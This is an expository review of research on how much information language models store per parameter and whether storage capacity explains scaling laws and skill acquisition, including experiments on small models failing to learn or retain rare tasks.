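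Two other studies found lower rates. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, repeated the biography test with a 27-million-parameter model and measured 1.72 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of small transformers, which had to memorise random labels. Capacity again grew linearly with model size, but at only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter.

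| Source | Material | Parameters | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1 million to 0.5 billion | 100 presentations | About 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1 million to 0.5 billion | 1,000 presentations | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | Biographies | 27 million | 1,000 presentations | 1.72 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Up to 0.3 million | Up to 40,000 presentations | 2.0 to 2.2 |
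| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 0.1 to 20 million | 1 million steps | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | 2.2 million | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |

Part of the difference comes from the length of training. The model that Tan and colleagues trained in full stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Morris and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps, so sequences in larger datasets appeared less often. With 8 million sequences, each appeared about 256 times, and the model memorised roughly 45% less than its capacity.

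Short training also affects estimates for real knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes. Basareh and colleagues point out that recall in that study kept improving for up to about 1,000 passes.

The training material also affects the measured capacity. A model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences and the names of universities and employers, but the measure counts only the facts about each person. With random tokens, everything the model learns about its training data counts. Basareh and colleagues also require every fact to be correct, while the other measures count partial knowledge. No study in the table isolates the separate effect of each of these differences.

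Parameter precision has little effect on capacity until it becomes very low. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found no noticeable loss when they rounded trained models to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared models rounded after training with models trained at low precision from the start.

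| Precision | Rounded after training (GPTQ method) | Trained at this precision | Trained at this precision with a late, short drop in learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Three possible values | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

A parameter with three possible values can hold at most 1.58 bits, so even the best result in the last row is far below the physical limit. A different learning-rate schedule multiplied measured capacity by 2.7 without adding a parameter, but by only 1.2 under the measure of Morris and colleagues, so the size of the gain also depends on how one counts stored information.

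These experiments used much smaller models than those in everyday use. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate for the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Ordinary training data would make that hard to achieve because it mixes useful facts with text that is not worth memorising. When only one training token in eight came from useful biographies, models stored 20 times less of the useful information after 100 presentations, but only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Putting a special marker before each useful text reduced the shortfall after 100 presentations from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

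## How do theories get from storage capacity to more skills?

Theories that link storage to skills usually assume that each skill takes up some of a model's limited storage, so a model with more parameters has room for more skills. Some of these theories can explain why language models improve smoothly as they grow, but none of those below derives the improvement from the exponential capacity of modern Hopfield networks. The hardest step is explaining how a stored pattern leads to a skill such as addition, which has to work on cases the model has never seen.

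In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Attention is an associative memory.
2. The memory of a larger model holds more patterns.
3. Skills are stored patterns or depend on them.
4. Larger models therefore have more skills.

Different authors support different parts of the argument that more storage capacity leads to more skills. Ramsauer and colleagues match attention with a Hopfield network, but their theorems are about patterns, not skills. The evidence that larger models store more is about their trained weights, while attention searches the context, so the argument uses "memory" for two different stores.

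Some patterns also take more capacity than others. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) finds that, in a simple linear memory, an input with $k$ possible next tokens takes $k$ times as much capacity as an input with only one.

Most of the theories explain a model's loss and say less about skills. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained in 2022, the loss is approximately

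$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{P^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{T^{0.28}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. Ten times as many parameters reduce the middle term by a factor of about 2.2. A theory of scaling has to explain why this term falls as a power of $P$.

### Training examples as stored patterns

*Beyond Scaling Laws* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applies the Hopfield account to a whole transformer to try to explain why larger models are not always better. MiniCPM, for example, has 2 billion parameters but performs about as well as some models with 7 or 13 billion.

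The patterns in their theory are training examples, not keys from a prompt. To place these patterns in the weights, they rely on earlier work that merged feed-forward layers into attention as additional trained vectors. Their energy is

$$E(s) = -\ln \sum_{\mu=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(-\|s - x^{\mu}\|^2\right).$$

The energy is at most the squared distance from the state to the nearest pattern, and at least that squared distance minus $\ln M$. Lowering the energy is therefore an approximate search for the nearest training example. If all patterns have the same length, expanding the square shows that this energy is twice that of Ramsauer and colleagues with $\beta = 2$, apart from a constant.

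The theory makes three strong assumptions:

- After training, the model has memorised every training example.
- Every test example lies inside a ball around some training example.
- The balls do not overlap.

Niu and colleagues divide the examples among the layers, so that each layer searches its own share and passes the result on. They then derive a lower limit on the loss,

$$L > \ln Z + \frac{1}{Z} \geq 1,$$

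where $Z$ adds up $e^{-\text{squared distance}}$ over all the balls of one layer. The limit is lowest when $Z = 1$. From this condition they conclude that the number of parameters should grow with the square of the amount of data, whereas the Chinchilla results favour increasing both in proportion.

The derivation does not establish the square. With the radius that Niu and colleagues choose for the balls, their bounds on $Z$ are

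$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{\pi d}}\, e^{-\sqrt{d/2\pi e}} \;\leq\; Z \;\leq\; \frac{M}{\sqrt{\pi d}}.$$

Setting the upper bound to 1 gives $d = M^2/\pi$, which is where the square comes from. But $Z$ can be far below its upper bound. A pattern in this theory is a whole sequence of token vectors, so for the small version of GPT-2, with 1,024 tokens of 768 numbers each, $d$ is 786,432. The two bounds then allow $Z = 1$ for any number of patterns between about 1,600 and $10^{96}$.

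Niu and colleagues also trained several models to test the limit on the loss.

| Model | Training data | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 billion tokens of web text | Above 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 90 million tokens of web text | Above 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 9 million tokens of web text | Fell towards 0 |
| Transformers with 6 and 10 layers | 2 million tokens of simple sentences, 68-word vocabulary | About 1 |

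These results are weak support. The model that broke the limit was trained on 9 million tokens and overfitted, so it comes closest to having memorised its data. Niu and colleagues say it broke the limit because its training examples were not well separated. The model trained on 9 billion tokens cannot have memorised them. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store only about 0.05 bits per token. The loss of about 1 in the last row may simply reflect how unpredictable the sentences are.

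In another test, they recorded the final vectors of a larger GPT-2 model for 80,000 passages. The typical distance from one vector to the nearest other was about 20, which suggests balls with a radius of 10. They compare this with a predicted radius of 7.7, which they calculated using the 1,024 numbers of a single token's vector. But the theory defines patterns as whole passages, and for passages of 256 tokens the same formula gives a radius of about 124.

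A correct theory of the loss would not by itself explain how models gain skills. To link loss to skills, Niu and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that certain abilities appear only once the loss has fallen below a threshold.

### A limited memory and a long tail

A simpler memory gives a clearer reason why errors fall as a power of size. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024) studies a matrix with $d^2$ entries that stores associations as a sum of outer products. The inputs follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, so the input of rank $i$ has probability $p_i \propto i^{-a}$, where $a > 1$. Several inputs may share an output, which limits this kind of memory to roughly $d$ associations.

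If the memory stores the $d$ most common inputs and fails on all others, its error rate is the total frequency of the others:

$$\sum_{i > d} p_i \;\propto\; \int_d^{\infty} i^{-a}\, di = \frac{d^{-(a-1)}}{a-1}.$$

For $a = 2$, the most common input makes up 61% of cases, the next 15% and the third 7%. The table assumes one stored association per dimension.

| Associations stored | Matrix entries | Frequency of the rarest stored input | Error rate |
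|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.61% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 400 | 0.15% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 1,600 | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| 80 | 6,400 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Each doubling of $d$ halves the error but requires four times as many parameters. The ten most frequent associations cover 94% of cases, while the forty ranked 41 to 80 add only 0.7 percentage points. The error follows a power law because the associations' frequencies do, and the number of stored associations grows only in proportion to $d$.

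The error depends on which inputs the memory stores and how it weights them. If it weights all inputs equally and there are many more than $d$ of them, interference can cause errors even on common ones. Weighting each association by its frequency avoids this overload, but the error then falls only as $d^{-(a-1)/2a}$. For $a = 2$, halving the error takes 16 times the dimension and 256 times the parameters. Cabannes and colleagues prove that storing only the most common inputs achieves the best possible rate for random vectors, apart from logarithmic factors.

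Gradient descent does not automatically find this solution. In their experiments, large steps stored new associations quickly but tended to overwrite old ones, while small steps preserved old associations but failed to store rare ones.

Limited data adds a second source of error. With $T$ training examples, the training data typically include only inputs up to a rank of about $T^{1/a}$, and the missing inputs add an error of about $T^{-(a-1)/a}$. The two errors are of similar size when $d$ is about $T^{1/a}$. Increasing $d$ beyond that point helps little, because the training data contain few additional inputs to store. For $a = 2$, the number of parameters, $d^2$, should therefore grow in proportion to the data.

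A more efficient memory would change the exponent. When every input has its own output, the memory can store about $d^2$ associations, up to a logarithmic factor, according to the threshold of Giorlandino and colleagues. The error would then still follow a power law, falling roughly as $d^{-2(a-1)}$. For $a = 2$, doubling the parameters would about halve the error.

### Skills in order of use

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues applied similar reasoning to skills in their quanta hypothesis. They proposed that models learn knowledge and skills in discrete units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. One example is the ability to continue a numerical sequence. Predicting text requires some quanta far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

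If the frequencies of use follow a power law with exponent $a$ and each quantum takes the same number of parameters, the loss from missing quanta falls as $P^{-(a-1)}$. A model may acquire each quantum suddenly, but the loss falls smoothly because it averages over thousands of them. The hypothesis doesn't depend on how quanta are stored, so it doesn't require a Hopfield network.

Cabannes and colleagues suggest that each association in their matrix could be one quantum. The two accounts differ in how many parameters an item takes, and the loss curve is consistent with both. If the number of items grows in proportion to the number of parameters, an exponent of 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, implies $a = 1.34$. If it grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as in the matrix of Cabannes and colleagues, the same exponent implies $a = 1.68$. To decide between them, researchers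 would need to measure independently how often each skill comes up in text, which is difficult without an agreed list of skills.

### Features that share dimensions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the same curves without assuming that small models lack items. It starts from superposition, where a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature is any property that the model keeps track of, such as the presence of a particular word.

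They used a small network that compresses a long list of features into $w$ numbers and is trained to restore the list. Here $w$ is the model's width, the size of its full token vector. They adjusted a training setting that shrinks or lengthens the feature vectors, which let them control how many features the network represented.

With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the $w$ most common features in perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest. If the feature frequencies follow a power law, the loss falls as $w^{-(a-1)}$, the same rate as for a memory that stores only the most common items.

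With strong superposition, every feature has a vector, but the vectors overlap, so an active feature also produces a false signal for the others. As in an associative memory, the dot product of two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{w}$, and the error is proportional to its square, $1/w$. Doubling the width therefore halves the error, even if the feature frequencies do not follow a power law. The loss fell faster only when a few features dominated, with $a$ above about 1.5.

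Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the squared overlaps between token vectors in the models' output matrices fell roughly as $1/w$. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as $w^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Token frequencies have $a$ close to 1, so the loss would hardly fall as a power of width if the models represented only the most common tokens.

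The comparison does not isolate width, because larger models in these families also have more layers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, therefore add a term for depth, so that the loss left after long training is

$$L = \frac{c_w}{w} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + L_0,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of layers and $L_0$ is the uncertainty of the text itself. They attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out each other's errors. A transformer has about $12w^2\ell$ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, $P$ grows as $w^3$, and the avoidable loss falls as $P^{-1/3}$, close to the measured $P^{-0.34}$.

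The formula fits the Chinchilla models well, but Liu and Gore say their hypothesis that these exponents are universal needs more testing. They calculate that when computing power is divided optimally, limited training accounts for half of the avoidable loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth. Overlapping features would then be only one reason larger models do better.

| Account | What a larger model gains | Why the loss follows a power law |
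|---|---|---|
| Cabannes and colleagues | More stored associations | The frequencies of the inputs follow one |
| Quanta hypothesis | More discrete skills | The frequencies of use follow one |
| Liu and colleagues | Less interference between features | Squared overlaps shrink as 1/width |

The difference matters for the argument from capacity because, if Liu and colleagues are right, a small model may represent the same features as a large one but confuse them more often. A skill could then improve with model size even if the number of stored items stayed the same.

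### Combinations of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) takes the scaling law as given and examines what a lower loss implies for skills, without modelling the memory. In this theory, every piece of text requires $k$ skills drawn at random from a large set. For example, a sentence about city councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" requires the reader to work out who "they" are, understand cause and effect, and know something about demonstrations.

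Arora and Goyal define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that need the skill. They assume that errors on these questions closely track the avoidable part of the loss. They then have to show that a model with a low overall error does not still fail completely at many skills.

Suppose the model makes errors on a fraction $\theta$ of the texts. A fraction $f$ of the skills can account for a share $q$ of all the skills in those texts only if

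$$k\theta\left[q \log \frac{q}{f} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-f}\right] \leq -\theta \log \theta - (1-\theta) \log(1-\theta).$$

The left side measures how unlikely such a concentration is when texts draw their skills at random. The right side measures how many ways there are to choose the texts with errors. For $k = 8$ and $\theta = 10\%$, the inequality implies that at least 80% of the skills have error rates of at most about 31%. If $\theta$ falls to 5%, the bound falls to about 16%.

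The same method covers combinations of skills. If the model makes errors on 5% of texts and we join the texts in pairs, at most 10% of the joined texts contain an error. Each joined text has 16 random skills, which form eight random pairs. The calculation for single skills at a 10% error rate therefore applies to pairs of skills at a 5% error rate and gives the same bound of 31%.

A tenfold increase in parameters and data roughly halves the avoidable loss, so each such increase extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs, then to groups of four and then eight. Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is competent at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be competent at most of the possible groups of eight. There are about $10^{32}$ such groups, so the training text can include only a tiny share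 of them.

This is the most direct of these arguments from scale to skills, and it explains how a model can handle combinations it has never seen. But it assumes that loss improves with scale, which a theory of memory would have to explain. It also assumes that texts mix skills at random, and its guarantees hold only for text like the training data. *Skill-Mix* (2023), which tests whether models can combine given skills in a short text, points out that the theory does not need to specify what combining skills means. A combination counts as mastered if the model correctly answers questions about the relevant texts, however it does so.

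The theory also does not predict how quickly the loss falls for a particular subject. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) illustrates that a lower loss need not improve every skill. Marín tested OPT models, a family from 2022, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy in arithmetic rose with size from 2.4% to 31%. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, accuracy stayed at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although the loss on these questions fell by 31%. The models are old and the test used only 250 questions per task, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

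### Why counting patterns does not count skills

A memory can store a fact once and return it when needed, but a skill has to produce the right result for new inputs. To add any two three-digit numbers by recall alone, a memory needs 810,000 associations, one for each ordered pair. The method taught in schools needs only a procedure for adding column by column and 200 cases, one for each ordered pair of digits with or without a carry. For ten-digit numbers, the table grows to $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ associations, while the method still needs only 200 cases. A model that replaced its table with the method would become more skilled while storing fewer patterns.

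An associative memory is designed to treat small differences from a stored pattern as errors and correct them. This can produce wrong answers in arithmetic, where a small difference changes the result. Suppose a memory has stored 312 + 464 = 776 and receives the cue 312 + 465. The nearest stored pattern may well be the first sum, and the memory would then return 776. Niu and colleagues assume that every test example lies close to a training example, which leaves out generalisation to cases like this one, where a similar input needs a different answer.

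A defender of the argument can reply that a pattern may be a reusable component and not a complete answer. The 200 digit sums are associations, and a model could apply them to every column of every addition. Cabannes and colleagues similarly prefer to view transformers as a combination of many hidden memories instead of one big one. For example, a token might lead one layer to retrieve the topic "linux", which could change how later layers process the word "terminal". The network of Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues also works this way, because it assembles images from stored parts.

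This reply makes it plausible that skills depend on stored patterns, but it means that the number of patterns doesn't determine the number of skills. Long multiplication can reuse the 200 digit sums and needs only 100 more patterns for the digit products, so the number of patterns a new skill adds depends on what the model already stores. Storing the components is also not enough, because a model with every digit sum will still fail at addition if it misaligns the columns or loses the carry. The procedure depends on how layers select and pass on information, which a count of retrievable patterns doesn't measure.

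Capacity can limit which components a model holds, but it does not determine which skills the model learns. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a small model can fail to learn a rare task even when its parameters could express a solution, because common tasks compete for the same neurons during training.

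## Do small models lack room for rare skills, or fail to keep what they learn?

Small models have both problems, and the lack of room causes much of the forgetting. Common tasks compete with a rare task for neurons, and they can also erase what the model has learned about the rare task before it appears again. Huang and colleagues derive this effect in a simple mathematical model and find signs of it in language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Other researchers have taught small models skills that such models usually miss, so a model that fails to learn a skill is not necessarily too small for it.

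### What more data cannot fix

Larger models learn more from the same amount of text, and Huang and colleagues argue that a small model can catch up only so far by training for longer. In a formula such as Chinchilla's, the loss has one term for parameters and another for data, and unlimited data removes only the data term. The table applies that formula without its constant term, which is the same for every model.

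| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 billion | Unlimited | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 billion | Unlimited | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

With enough data, the 3-billion-parameter model would match the 70-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion-parameter model never would. The smallest model must therefore be unable to learn some of what the largest one learns.

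Huang and colleagues present this only as motivation, because the power law might not hold for unlimited data. The total loss also doesn't show what the small model is missing. The model could be slightly worse at everything or fail completely at some tasks. To find out which, they built a mixture of tasks of known frequency and difficulty.

### Which features a narrow model keeps

The mixture has up to 32 regression tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task is to compute certain features of it, which are weighted sums of those numbers. A feature's strength is the error from leaving it out. A model of width $w$ compresses the input into $w$ numbers, then computes the answer with separate output weights for each task.

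Leaving out a feature of strength $\lambda$ from a task with frequency $\pi$ adds $\pi\lambda$ to the average loss. The features are perpendicular, so these losses add up. The best model of width $w$ therefore keeps the $w$ features with the highest $\pi\lambda$, which Huang and colleagues call a feature's utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the examples and has two features, with strengths of 1 and 0.25. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature with a strength of 1. The common task's features have utilities of 0.9 and 0.225, and the rare task's feature has a utility of 0.1.

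| Width | Features kept | Loss on the common task | Loss on the rare task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stronger common feature | 0.25 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 2 | Both common features | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model of width 2 learns nothing about the rare task, although it could solve that task perfectly by giving up the weaker common feature. That would raise the average loss from 0.1 to 0.225, and training minimises average loss. If the rare task made up more than 20% of the examples, the same model would keep the rare feature instead.

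A rare feature survives only if the model's width reaches a critical value, the smallest $w$ at which the $w$-th highest utility among the common tasks' features is no higher than the rare feature's. In the example, the critical width is 3 because the common task has no third feature to compete with the rare one.

The losses of models trained by gradient descent closely matched these predictions. After a million training steps instead of 100,000, the narrow models' loss on the tasks they had missed was still close to that of a model that always predicts the average answer. Frequency alone did not determine the order of learning, since models can learn a rarer but simpler task before a more common one whose strength is spread over many features. Under the quanta hypothesis, models also learn the most useful items first, but here the order follows from minimising the loss.

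### Forgetting between appearances

The ranking by utility describes where training ends, but not how a model loses a rare task that it has already seen. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that two tasks share. The neuron's weights form a vector of length 1, and the two tasks pull it in perpendicular directions. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the vector and the common task's direction. A rare example increases the angle, and each common example then reduces it again. If $\theta$ is small and the learning rate is $\eta$, the angle after $G$ common steps is about

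$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, about 14% of the rare task's effect remains after 100 training steps on the common task, and less than 0.01% remains after 500. If the model has two neurons, each can specialise in one task, and the model retains the rare one.

In a wider network, the common tasks push the weights only as long as the model still has something to learn about them. Let $\delta$ be the part of the average loss that comes from common features the model has not yet captured, and let $u_1$ be the highest utility of any common feature. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient from the common tasks has a size of at most

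$$2\sqrt{u_1\,\delta}.$$

Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the strongest possible push by a factor of 10. A wide model can learn the common tasks almost completely, and their updates then become too weak to overwrite anything else. In a model below the critical width, any move towards the rare feature displaces a more useful common one, so the model learns a little from each rare example and then forgets it as later training reverses the change.

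To test this explanation, they kept the total frequency of a rare task fixed and changed only the gap between its appearances. They withheld the task for 64 to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch. A task that makes up 0.06% of the data would then appear as about 20 examples every 64 steps or about 400 every 1,280 steps. Longer gaps reduced what models of every width had learned by the end, and the reduction was far larger in narrow models.

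The ranking by utility cannot explain this difference, because it depends only on each task's total frequency. Forgetting is one explanation, and measurements during training show it directly. In narrow models, the rare task's signal rose each time the task appeared and fell almost to zero before the next appearance. In wide models, enough of the signal remained for later appearances to raise it further. Another possible explanation is that a single update from 400 examples teaches less than 20 updates from 20 examples each, since the training procedure limits the size of an update.

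### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of openly available language models. They trained versions with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models differ mainly in width, with token vectors of 64 numbers in the smallest and 4,096 in the largest.

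They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and has to predict a third token that indicates whether the first has the lower number. In modular addition, it has to predict the token whose number is the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. They made half of them available for training and used the other half to test whether the model had learned the rule.

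The frequency ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, 50,000 batches include about 5,000 examples, an average of one per training pair.

Only the larger models learned the less frequent tasks. They answered held-out pairs correctly, so they had not just memorised examples. In modular addition, only larger models showed grokking, and only when the task was more frequent. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and later starts to solve new ones.

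Comparing models at equal language-modelling loss helps to separate slow learning from a lasting failure. With roughly 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes had nearly the same task loss at a given language-modelling loss, though the larger ones improved faster. With one example per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another, and their task loss levelled off while the larger models kept improving. Spacing also mattered, as one example in every batch led to a lower task loss than 100 examples in every hundredth batch.

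Huang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary text disturbs the neurons that matter for the comparison task. They calculated the direction in which these neurons' weights should move to improve at the task, then measured the cosine between that direction and the gradient from ordinary text, where 0 means the two are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.0001 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. For batches that included the task, the cosine for the whole batch was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the larger model but varied widely from batch to batch in the smaller one.

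These figures are weaker evidence of erasure than the results on the regression tasks. A positive cosine means ordinary text moved the small model's weights slightly *towards* the task on average. Huang and colleagues attribute this to random collisions, so the large swings are more informative than the average. Geometry also explains part of the difference. A neuron in the larger model has 2,048 incoming weights instead of 192, and random vectors with that many dimensions overlap about a third as much. This is consistent with width reducing interference, but it would be true of any task.

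Huang and colleagues regard their explanation as a partial account of scaling. Limits on what a model can express and differences in how efficiently it uses data may also contribute. The researchers did not test larger language models or ones trained far longer than usual, and they inserted only two tasks, at frequencies similar to those of tasks OLMo learns from ordinary text. The language-model runs therefore can't show that a small model would never learn a rare task.

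### Room for each task but not for all of them

The inserted tasks contain little information. Storing the order of 100 tokens takes about 525 bits. The answers to all 5,000 training pairs in modular addition take only about 33,000 bits, which would fit in 17,000 parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The smallest OLMo model has 7 million parameters, so storage for the task on its own is not the obstacle.

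A small model still doesn't have enough width for all the tasks together. Capacity limits how much the model can learn in total, while frequency and strength determine what it learns first. Two models of the same size can end up with different skills if their training mixtures differ, so any inference from capacity to skills has to take the training data into account.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for facts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the model recalled almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. If each biography contains about 47 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's study, the whole set would take up only about a tenth of the model's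 capacity.

Their explanation compares the value of storing a fact with that of using the same capacity for web text. If the loss on web text falls as $P^{-\alpha}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters, one more parameter reduces it by an amount proportional to $P^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A fact is worth storing only if it appears often enough that storing it reduces the loss by more than that. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should therefore fall as $P^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often.

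This may also explain why useless text did little lasting harm in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Their models perhaps had little to gain from using capacity on it, whereas models keep benefiting from using more capacity on web text.

Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. Their theory, like the ranking by utility, assumes that training finds the best use of the available capacity, and it doesn't include forgetting. The main evidence that retention also matters therefore comes from the experiments with different gaps.

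Neither theory establishes exactly how much room a language model has. The regression model is linear, and representing more features than it has dimensions does not improve it. Liu and colleagues found that features do overlap in language models, so a language model of width $w$ may keep many more than $w$ features, with some interference between them.

### Teaching small models what they miss

Both theories predict that a small model can learn a rare task if the task becomes common enough. Gu and colleagues tested this by discarding data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When they trained it on a random 56% of the set, each remaining biography appeared more often, and the model recalled about 40% of the facts in the full set. With 62.5% of the biographies, recall was near zero. In a test with real biographies from Wikipedia,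 they added very short versions of the facts without increasing the total share of biographies, which multiplied the number of facts learned by 20.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar effect with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about 0.5 billion parameters, and trained 80 copies from different random starting weights. When 5% of the training data came from MMLU, most copies scored near zero because they did not give valid answers. With 10% MMLU data, some copies failed and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or more. A model three times as large did so with only 10% MMLU data. The experiment mostly measures whether a model learns the answer format, so it is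 weak evidence about knowledge.

Models of the same size have the same room, so lack of room alone can't explain why some copies learn a skill and others don't. Zhao and colleagues also trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed. The smallest models with a successful run were well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Models with only one layer never succeeded, however wide they were, which does suggest a limit on what they can express.

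Some of these failures may happen because the model never finds a solution. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, another family of open models. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at copying a sequence of numbers, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The skill appeared abruptly when attention heads learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Inserting these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before that point gave it most of the skill, so the rest of the model was nearly ready to do the task.

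Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit from having more heads to search for the right pattern in parallel. The OLMo models in Huang and colleagues' experiments also gain heads as they grow, from 8 to 32, so better search could explain some of those results. The blog post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) proposes training small models to copy the attention patterns of large ones. It does not establish whether small models miss these patterns because they cannot express them or because they search inefficiently.

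Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", offers a more direct test. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the task was to find 6 relevant inputs among 100 and report whether their product is positive. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100. The student learned as fast as the teacher when it trained on the outputs of a series of versions of the teacher saved during the teacher's training. It did not learn as fast from the finished teacher alone, because that teacher's answers were essentially the same as the correct labels. Outputs saved halfway through the teacher's sudden improvement also showed which individual inputs mattered.

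The student therefore had enough room and lacked only guidance in its search. But it had just one task to learn, so the experiment does not show that distillation can protect a rare skill from common ones. Results for language models are mixed. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) found that even small, undertrained teachers can improve larger students, and that strengthening the teacher can reduce the benefit. It measured the effect on pretraining in general, not on particular skills that small models miss.

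Rehearsal can help a small model keep a skill it has learned. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition, one after another. With ordinary training, each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When the model also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself, it kept all four skills, so the forgetting was not due to a lack of room.

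Rehearsal did not fully prevent forgetting when the model was nearly full. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters mainly on English and then taught them Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn more Spanish only by losing some of its English.
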